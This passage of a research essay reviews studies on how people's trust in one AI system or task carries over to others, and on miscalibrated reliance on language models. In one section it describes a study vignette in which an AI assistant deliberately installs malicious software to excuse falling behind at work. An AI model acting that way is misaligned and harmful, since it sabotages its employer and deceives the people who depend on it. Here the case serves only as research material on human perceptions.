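These studies compared an AI's failure with a person's. No group read about a success, and no group read nothing, so we can't tell how much trust people lost. Some of the gap might have existed beforehand if people already expected algorithms to make more mistakes. Longoni and colleagues argue against this because a general dislike of algorithms should have persisted after people read the text about contractors. That argument is reasonable for their estimates of error but less convincing for the one study that asked about trust. In that study, people trusted a police department much less if it used an algorithm to prevent child abuse (2.52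 against 4.02), but many people might object to that use of an algorithm even if they hadn't read about a failure.

Manoli, Pauketat and Anthis (2024), in *The AI Double Standard*, did include a neutral comparison. Participants read about an assistant at work that either deliberately installed malicious software, as an excuse for falling behind, or followed standard procedure. They then rated how likely that assistant, and others of its kind, would be to act immorally:

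| Who acted, and the group people judged | After neutral act | After immoral act | Rise |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A chatbot; chatbot assistants | 2.74 | 3.93 | 1.19 |
| A human; human assistants | 2.67 | 3.49 | 0.82 |
| An AI called Ezal; all AIs | 2.51 | 3.61 | 1.10 |
| A human called Ezal; all humans | 4.05 | 4.15 | 0.10 |

The first two rows come from a study of 720 people, in which the two rises didn't differ significantly (p = .07). But the sabotage raised the rating of the guilty human much more than that of the guilty chatbot. The rise for chatbots in general was 63% of the rise for the guilty chatbot, compared with 31% for humans. So even in this study, more of the blame may have carried over between chatbots than between humans.

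In the second study, with 684 people, one AI's sabotage clearly made people think worse of all AIs, while one human's sabotage barely changed what they thought of humanity. The "double standard" in the title refers to this difference in how much opinions changed. Even after reading about the guilty AI, people thought AIs less likely than humans to act immorally (3.61 against 4.15). They had also known many humans before they read about Ezal, so one more should make little difference to their opinion of humanity.

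The ratings measure moral character, which is closer to integrity than to competence, and not willingness to depend on a system. Deliberately sabotaging an office is also an unusual way for a chatbot to fail. People who read that a chatbot got a tax rule wrong might draw a narrower conclusion.

### One system or separate parts

*Enhancing component specific trust with consumer automated systems through humanness design* (Lopez, 2022) distinguishes two ways of responding when one part of a system fails. If a car's adaptive cruise control fails, a driver with component-specific trust loses trust only in the cruise control, while a driver with system-wide trust also loses trust in the car's other automated features.

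Airline passengers seem to show system-wide trust. In *Using System-wide Trust Theory to Analyze Passenger Loss of Trust*, people who learned that the oxygen masks had failed also trusted the plane's other automated devices less. In most cases, trust in these devices was lower by nearly as much as trust in the masks. The paper points out that the devices are logically independent. But passengers may have inferred that an airline with faulty masks neglects maintenance, which would be a good reason to doubt the rest of the plane.

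Experience may help people judge the parts of a system separately. According to PsyPost's *Study on fighter pilots and drone swarms sheds light on the dynamics*, one unreliable drone didn't significantly lower experienced fighter pilots' trust in the reliable drones in the same system. Someone opening a chatbot for the first time lacks that experience and doesn't know which parts it shares with a search engine, or with a chatbot that made the news for inventing court cases.

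AI agents that work in teams face the same choice when a teammate fails. In *Trust Between AI Agents*, Chen (2026) had language models play an escape game in teams of four. Newer models have since overtaken the ones tested. Three players ran on the same model and the fourth followed a script. Checking a teammate's answer cost a coin, but using a wrong answer could eliminate the player. Chen counted a model as trusting when it checked less often than a version of itself with no memory of earlier games.

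Four of the six models checked 60 to 85% less when the scripted player was always right. Chen reports that after that player made one mistake in the first game, GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3.1 Pro concentrated their checks on it, while Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 rechecked the whole team. This is based on the share of checks that went to the player who had failed. Multiplying the shares by the number of checks per game gives a different picture:

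| Model | Checks on the scripted player: no failure | After one failure | Checks on the other players: no failure | After one failure |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5.1 | 0.06 | 0.56 | 0.36 | 0.62 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.00 | 0.76 | 0.63 | 2.00 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.16 | 0.52 | 1.17 | 1.59 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.53 | 0.54 | 1.67 | 1.65 |

Gemini singled out the player who had failed, but it also increased its checks on the other players more than any other model did. Sonnet hardly reacted to a single failure. The figures are approximate and come from only five or ten runs per model in each condition, so the differences between models could easily change with more data.

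Some of the extra checking was probably sensible. The agents never saw the wrong answer and had to infer from a disagreement or an elimination that somebody had made a mistake. When it isn't clear who is at fault, caution towards the whole team is reasonable. A person who gets a wrong answer from a chatbot that searches the web is in a similar position, since the error could come from the chatbot, the search engine or the page it found.

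Two failures in a row led Sonnet to aim 57% of its checks at the scripted player, compared with 24% when the two failures were far apart. These results don't show how people would react, but the same experiment would be easy to run with people.

### Does distrust spread further than trust?

People who warn that one bad AI could spoil trust in all the others often assume that distrust spreads further than trust. The studies above mostly can't test this, because the one by Okuoka and colleagues included only successes, while those by Longoni and colleagues and by Manoli and colleagues, and the one of airline passengers, included only failures. Their effect sizes are also hard to compare because the situations differ so much, from a parked car to a sabotaged office.

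Biswas and colleagues let people see one assistant both succeed and fail, but they fitted a single straight line to how beliefs carried over from task to task, which treats good and bad experiences as carrying over equally. Their evidence is also a little weaker than their main result suggests. When they compared each participant's answers only with that participant's other answers, the carry-over was no longer significant (p = .41), although this is a poor test with just two changes of task per person.

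In the best comparison so far, trust spread from one robot to another but distrust didn't. Hei, Gioumatzidou and colleagues (2026), in *Investigating Cross-Agent Trust Transfer*, had people make drawings with two robots. A small humanoid gave accurate or inaccurate advice, and a robotic arm carried out the actions with high or low reliability. Accurate advice raised trust in both robots, while inaccurate advice didn't change trust in the arm.

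This may be because people credit a good drawing to everyone who contributed to it, while it is obvious who to blame for bad advice. Participants could also watch the arm work and judge it for themselves, which the translator can't do with a chatbot she hasn't opened. The lack of a significant drop also doesn't prove that there was no drop. In the other direction, the arm's reliability made no significant difference to how much people followed the humanoid's advice. When both robots performed badly, people relied on them less and took longer to decide.

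I suspect part of the disagreement is about what "further" means. Suppose the translator thinks the search engine and the chatbot each have an 80% chance of being right, and that if one is right, the other is more likely to be. If she sees the search engine get something right, her trust in the chatbot might rise by 2 percentage points. A wrong answer should then lower it by 8 points. The possible rises and falls have to balance out on average (0.8 × 2 = 0.2 × 8), because otherwise she should have changed her estimate already.

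The same arithmetic applies if a success raises her trust in the search engine by 5 points and a failure lowers it by 20. Her trust in the chatbot then rises by 2 points or falls by 8, so 40% of the change carries over in both cases. The failure has four times the effect of the success, but distrust hasn't spread proportionally more than trust.

To show that failure transfers more readily than success, researchers would need to find that a larger share of the change in trust carries over to the other system after a failure than after a success. That requires measuring trust in both systems before and after some people see a success and others see a failure. By this arithmetic, failures will become more damaging as AI improves. If the translator expected both products to be right 95% of the time, a failure would lower trust in the chatbot 19 times as much as a success would raise it.

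## Where perceived similarity misleads users of language models

Trust carries over between tasks that look alike to the user, but a language model may do well at one and badly at the other. Suppose a chatbot correctly explains to a translator when a home office counts as a business expense. Calculating her deduction seems easier, so she trusts the chatbot with that too. But the explanation draws on tax law, which appears often in the model's training text, while the deduction requires arithmetic with her own rent and floor area, which the model may get wrong.

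Researchers call trust calibrated when it matches how well a system performs. If the translator expects the chatbot to be right 70% of the time at everything, and it is right 90% of the time on rules and 50% on sums, her trust is correct on average but too low for rules and too high for sums. *A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence* (2026) argues that a model can be very good on average and still be hard to use well if its reliability varies and users can't tell where it is weak. Even a small change in phrasing or formatting can make a model fail at a task it would otherwise get right.

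The newest systems still perform unevenly across tasks. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) measures how the company's coding agents, which carry out tasks on their own, perform in its research. According to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026), the agents succeeded without human help at an estimated 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs for problems, but only 25% of those that involved writing code to run and serve models. An outsider might describe both as technical work on AI models and expect similar results.

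### A chatbot that looks like a search engine

A translator types a question about rent into a language model's text box and gets an answer with three sources under it. This resembles her search engine, so she is likely to treat the sources like search results.

A search engine collects pages in advance and ranks them when a user enters a query. A result may be out of date or irrelevant, but the page existed when the search engine last visited it. After years of searching, users probably take this for granted.

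A chatbot that answers without searching writes a reference as it writes everything else, by repeatedly choosing a likely next piece of text. References to tax rulings follow a regular pattern of court, date and number, and the model can produce that pattern whether or not the ruling exists. OpenAI acknowledged that GPT-5, an earlier model, could sometimes invent citations that appear plausible, but gave no rate. Many chatbots now search the web, which makes an invented source less likely but leaves other ways to go wrong:

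| What she may take for granted | Search engine | Chatbot that searches | Chatbot that doesn't search |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The source exists | Yes, at least until recently | Yes, if the link comes from the search | Not guaranteed |
| The source supports the answer | She reads the page and decides | Not guaranteed | Not guaranteed |

Spot checks give little protection against invented references. If 95% of a chatbot's references are real and a user needs five, the chance that at least one is invented is about 23% (1 − 0.95⁵). If she opens two, both will exist about 90% of the time, and she may stop checking.

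*Epistemological Fault Lines Between Human and Artificial Intelligence* (2025) notes that people treat fluency and confidence as signs of credibility, and that language models can be fluent and confident when they are wrong. A poor website often looks poor, but a chatbot may present real and invented rulings in equally polished prose. This may be why links in Li and Aral's experiment raised trust about as much when some of them were broken or invented.

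### What people infer from one answer

Vafa and colleagues studied how people judge a language model's ability to answer one question after seeing its answer to another. Participants estimated how likely an unnamed model was to answer a question correctly. They then saw how it had answered a different question and could revise their estimate. The survey drew its questions from 79 sets of test tasks, on subjects from mathematics to law, and collected 18,972 responses.

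For most randomly chosen pairs of questions, people didn't change their estimate. The researchers therefore trained a program to find pairs that would change people's minds, and used more of those.

They then tested how well several programs could predict these changes. Given one pair that changed people's estimates and one that didn't, the best program would rank them correctly 81% of the time. The figure was 69% for a simple rule based only on whether the first answer was right and whether both questions came from the same set. So people's sense of which questions belong together is fairly predictable, and it makes finer distinctions than subject alone. But the researchers drew the test pairs from those their program rated most and least likely to change people's estimates, so ordinary pairs would probably be harder to predict.

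The best program also predicted that people would revise their estimates more often after a wrong answer (46%) than after a right one (32%). For example, a wrong answer to a basic question about colour would change people's expectations about a complex chemistry question, but a correct answer would hardly change them.

People can be badly wrong when they use a language model's answer to one question to predict how it will do on another. Llama-2, a 2023 model, correctly identified the positions three players ended up in after a series of swaps in a football match, then failed a nearly identical question. It also correctly answered a question about Hume's moral philosophy but failed to identify which of two acts, a stabbing or taking away a child's games, was clearly wrong. In both cases, seeing the correct answer had made people more confident that the model would get the other question right.

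A more capable model can have a lower success rate in use. Vafa and colleagues imagine one model that can do only arithmetic, and another that can also do multivariable calculus but not single-variable calculus. Suppose a user works out the first model's limits and gives it ten arithmetic questions, all of which it gets right. She assumes the second model can do all mathematics and gives it ten questions each on arithmetic, single-variable calculus and multivariable calculus. It gets 20 of the 30 right, so it gives more correct answers than the first model but also makes ten mistakes she didn't expect.

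The researchers looked for this pattern in eight real models. Their score gives credit for confidence in answers that turn out right and for doubt about answers that turn out wrong. The more certain a user needs to be before relying on the model, the more the doubt counts. These are the scores for three of the models, where 1 is the best possible:

| Model | User who needs 50% confidence | User who needs 99% confidence |
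| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4 | .569 | .379 |
| Llama-2 (70B) | .512 | .381 |
| Alpaca (7B) | .466 | .392 |

GPT-4, the most capable of the eight models, ranked first when the stakes were low and last when they were high. Vafa and colleagues concluded that larger models can give people false confidence.

The high-stakes result is weaker than it sounds. The gap between GPT-4 and Alpaca is only .013 and comes from 500 sampled pairs of questions, so it could be noise. The score also divides by the highest total each model could have reached, which largely removes the advantage of making fewer mistakes. In the last column, the score mostly reflects how much people would doubt a model's ability to answer the questions it got wrong. They would have given GPT-4 and Alpaca each a little over a 60% chance of answering those questions correctly.

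If people trust about 60% of each model's wrong answers, they will trust 12 mistakes from a model that gets 20 questions in 100 wrong and 36 from one that gets 60 wrong. The results therefore suggest that people are no better at anticipating a capable model's mistakes than a weak model's, but not that they would be safer with the weak model.

All eight models are long out of date. The survey is more useful as evidence of how people reason, although that may also have changed as more people have used chatbots.

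### Expecting AI to find the same things hard

People may generalise badly because they judge an AI as they would judge a person. Dreyfuss and Raux (2024), in *Human Learning about AI*, call this human projection. In their model, people assume that an AI has a single level of ability and that what is hard for humans is also hard for the AI:

perceived difficulty for AI = λ × difficulty for humans + (1 − λ) × actual difficulty for AI

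Here λ is the degree of projection, from 0 (none) to 1 (complete), and difficulty is the share of attempts that fail. Suppose an AI fails at 20% of both easy and hard problems, while humans fail at 10% of the easy ones and 80% of the hard ones. A person with a λ of 0.7 will then expect the AI to fail at 13% of the easy problems and 62% of the hard ones.

Dreyfuss and Raux collected 414 multiple-choice problems from an international school mathematics test. They measured how many adults got each one wrong, then gave the problems to the version of ChatGPT available in August 2023. It answered 82% correctly, and its success was almost unrelated to how hard people found each problem.

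The researchers then paid 911 people to predict ChatGPT's answers and 222 to predict a randomly chosen person's. Participants expected problems that were harder for people to be harder for ChatGPT too, but the effect was about half as strong as for predictions about a person. For each 10-percentage-point increase in the share of people who had failed a problem, they expected ChatGPT's success rate to fall by 3.2 points and a person's by about 6.5. After seeing one of ChatGPT's results, they lost more confidence in it if it had failed an easy problem than a hard one, and gained more if it had solved a hard problem than an easy one.

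The same reasoning would be sensible for a human tutor. Someone who can solve an equation can nearly always add fractions, so a mistake with fractions suggests that they may also get equations wrong. For that version of ChatGPT, a mistake with fractions was much weaker evidence of trouble with equations.

Dreyfuss and Raux also ran a field experiment with Dewey, a chatbot that answers parents' questions. They took real conversations in which Dewey had misunderstood the question, and paired answers that parents had rated equally useless. One answer in each pair was a mistake a person might make, and the other was stranger. In their illustration, a parent asks which brand of car seat to buy. The more humanlike mistake is to explain where to install one, and the stranger mistake is to explain which baby food is best.

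Trust fell 75% more among the 454 parents who saw the stranger mistakes than among the 451 who saw the more human ones. When the researchers offered the parents a link to either Dewey or parenting articles, 39% of those who had seen the stranger mistakes chose Dewey, compared with 49% of the others. Only about six people (1.3%) in the first group and 15 (3.3%) in the second went on to use it.

Most answers from the chatbot Dewey are useful, so the parents who gave up on it were probably too pessimistic. But people can learn more about a chatbot from one useless answer than from another that is equally useless. To find out whether people overreact to strange mistakes, researchers would have to check whether chatbots that make such mistakes also make more mistakes overall.

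More recent studies suggest that projection isn't limited to old models or to mathematics. For example, in an experiment by Anthis and colleagues, errors on easy diagrams affected people's expectations more than errors on harder ones. *Human Misperception of Generative-AI Alignment* (2025) asked people to predict what GPT-4o would choose on behalf of a human user. On average, their predictions were much closer to what other people chose than to what GPT-4o chose. A user who projects human values onto a chatbot may therefore misjudge its advice even if she knows exactly how capable it is.

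### How students' trust in ChatGPT varies by task

People do trust language models more for some tasks than for others. For *What Shapes User Trust in ChatGPT?*, Bouyzourn and Birch surveyed 115 students at the University of Edinburgh, two thirds of them in computer science, and interviewed four. The students trusted ChatGPT most with coding and summarising, and least with entertainment and producing citations.

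The students seem to have known that references were a weak point, which is encouraging for the search engine case. Yet trust in ChatGPT's references correlated more strongly with overall trust in ChatGPT than any other factor measured. The researchers interpret this as automation bias, a tendency to accept a machine's output uncritically.

Other explanations are possible. If nearly everyone trusts ChatGPT to summarise, ratings of its references can separate trusting students from sceptical ones better than ratings of its summaries can. Some students may also have checked ChatGPT's references, found them accurate and come to trust it more. The survey doesn't show whether trust in references spread to other tasks or general trust spread to references.

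Students who said they understood how language models work trusted ChatGPT somewhat less (3.06 out of 5, against 3.35). Knowing that a model generates its references could make it seem less like a search engine, though the survey didn't test this.

### When a chatbot seems to think like its user

A chatbot can also approach a task in a similar way to the user. Like similarity between tasks, this could mislead people, because a chatbot that reasons as they do may also make the same mistakes.

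In *The Task Matters* (2025), Liang, Crowston and You had 236 people each do one of four tasks: complete a number series, think of unusual uses for an object, plan a city trip or make decisions in an island survival problem. Participants then saw ChatGPT's answer and method for the same task. They rated how similarly they and ChatGPT approached it, how much they trusted ChatGPT with it and whether they would use ChatGPT for such tasks again.

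People who saw more similarity trusted ChatGPT more on the survival problem (a path coefficient of .494), the unusual uses (.357) and the trip (.324). The coefficient for the number series, .213, was not significant. The researchers had expected similarity not to matter for creative tasks, where people might want ideas unlike their own. But one participant thought similar answers meant that ChatGPT's were "accurate and trustable".

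The paper concludes that the effect of similarity depends on the type of task, but the evidence is thin, with only 55 to 62 people per task. A significant coefficient for one task and a non-significant one for another don't show that the effects differ. Judging by the reported confidence intervals, even the gap between the survival problem and the number series could be due to chance (p is roughly .08).

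Liang and colleagues didn't vary how similar ChatGPT's thinking seemed to participants' own. Participants who were impressed by ChatGPT may have been more willing to say that it thinks as they do.

If the pattern is real, it is the opposite of what would help people most. There are many ways to get a number series wrong, so when a person and a chatbot independently reach the same number, that number is probably right. Agreement about the uses of an object is much weaker evidence that either list is good.

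### Does first-hand use correct the mistake?

Using a chatbot might correct a person's excessive trust in it, but the Edinburgh survey doesn't establish whether it does. Students who used ChatGPT more than once a week trusted it more (3.43 out of 5) than those who used it less (2.85). This difference doesn't show how use affects trust, because people who trust a chatbot have more reason to use it, and disappointed users may have stopped. It also doesn't show which group's trust was closer to ChatGPT's actual performance.

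Interviewees' trust changed in both directions. One student came to trust ChatGPT for finding information, then looked up its references and found that they didn't exist. Another came to trust it more because the answers he checked were accurate or close enough, though he still didn't fully trust it with important work. Both had checked ChatGPT's output, so the checking may have corrected their trust, rather than the use itself.

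Dreyfuss and Raux tested learning from feedback more directly in another experiment, in which 117 people made 60 choices between giving a mathematics problem to a human or to an AI. Half the problems were easy for humans, who solved 78% of them, and half were hard for humans, who solved 23%. The AI solved 66% of each half. Participants could see whether each problem was easy or hard for humans, and after each choice they learned whether the human or AI they had picked had solved it.

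The best policy was to give the AI only the problems that humans find hard. After 60 rounds, 34% of participants still chose the AI for everything when it had a name and a human-like manner, compared with 15% when the researchers presented it as a "black box". A larger share found the best policy with the black box (73%) than with the human-like AI (55%).

So most people did learn to treat the two kinds of problem differently, which is better than the researchers' theory would predict. In the theory, a person who projects human difficulty onto the AI never settles on using it for only one kind, because when she sees it do well at hard problems, she concludes that it must be better at easy ones too.

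Some of the remaining mistakes were probably bad luck. The AI was worse than the human on easy problems, but a participant who tried each of them on 15 easy problems would see the AI do at least as well about three times in ten. Using the AI for everything also didn't hurt results much, with 66% of problems solved on average instead of 72%.

Luck can't easily explain the difference between the human-like AI and the black box, because the success rates were the same. Dreyfuss and Raux think presenting the AI as a black box reduced projection. It may also have simply made people trust the AI less. People would then have been quicker to take the easy problems away from it, but would still have seen its large advantage on the hard ones.

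People can also be slow to change their minds. Suppose the translator's initial trust in the chatbot is 70%, held as firmly as if she had already seen seven successes and three failures. The chatbot then gets three of its next ten answers right. By Bayes' rule her trust should fall to 50%, but at the half speed Biswas and colleagues measured, it falls only to about 58%. *Capturing Humans' Mental Models of AI* (2023) similarly found that people expected an AI's abilities to be correlated even after seeing evidence that they weren't.

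Feedback is also one-sided outside the laboratory. If the translator trusts the chatbot too much with her taxes, she will use it and may discover a mistake. If she trusts it too little with letters, she won't ask it to write any and will never find out that it writes them well. The parents who turned Dewey down after seeing a strange mistake were in this second position.

More seriously, people often never see the mistakes. Participants in these experiments learned whether each answer was right, but a wrong figure in a tax return may go unnoticed for years or forever. If the chatbot is right 80% of the time and the translator notices only a quarter of its mistakes, it will seem to her to be right 95% of the time. Using it more will make her more confident in that wrong estimate.

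A user could ask the chatbot how sure it is, but this isn't a reliable substitute for checking. *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?* (2025) found that the models it tested were overconfident about which tasks they could solve. They remained overconfident after repeated failures, although some, particularly Claude models, became much less so.

What a user learns about an AI system can also go out of date. EconoTimes reports that in October 2026 OpenAI's agents completed 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. Some of the increase may come from changes in the tasks researchers assigned. But a researcher who had carefully calibrated her trust in the agents in March might well have trusted them too little by October.

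An experiment lasting a few months could separate the effect of use from the effect of feedback. Researchers would measure new users' trust in their search engine and in a chatbot before the first conversation. Everyone would then use the chatbot for the same kinds of task, and researchers would regularly tell a randomly chosen half which of its answers had been wrong. If use alone corrects transferred trust, the link between initial trust in the search engine and trust in the chatbot should fade in both groups. If people need to see the mistakes, the link should fade mainly in the group that is told about them.
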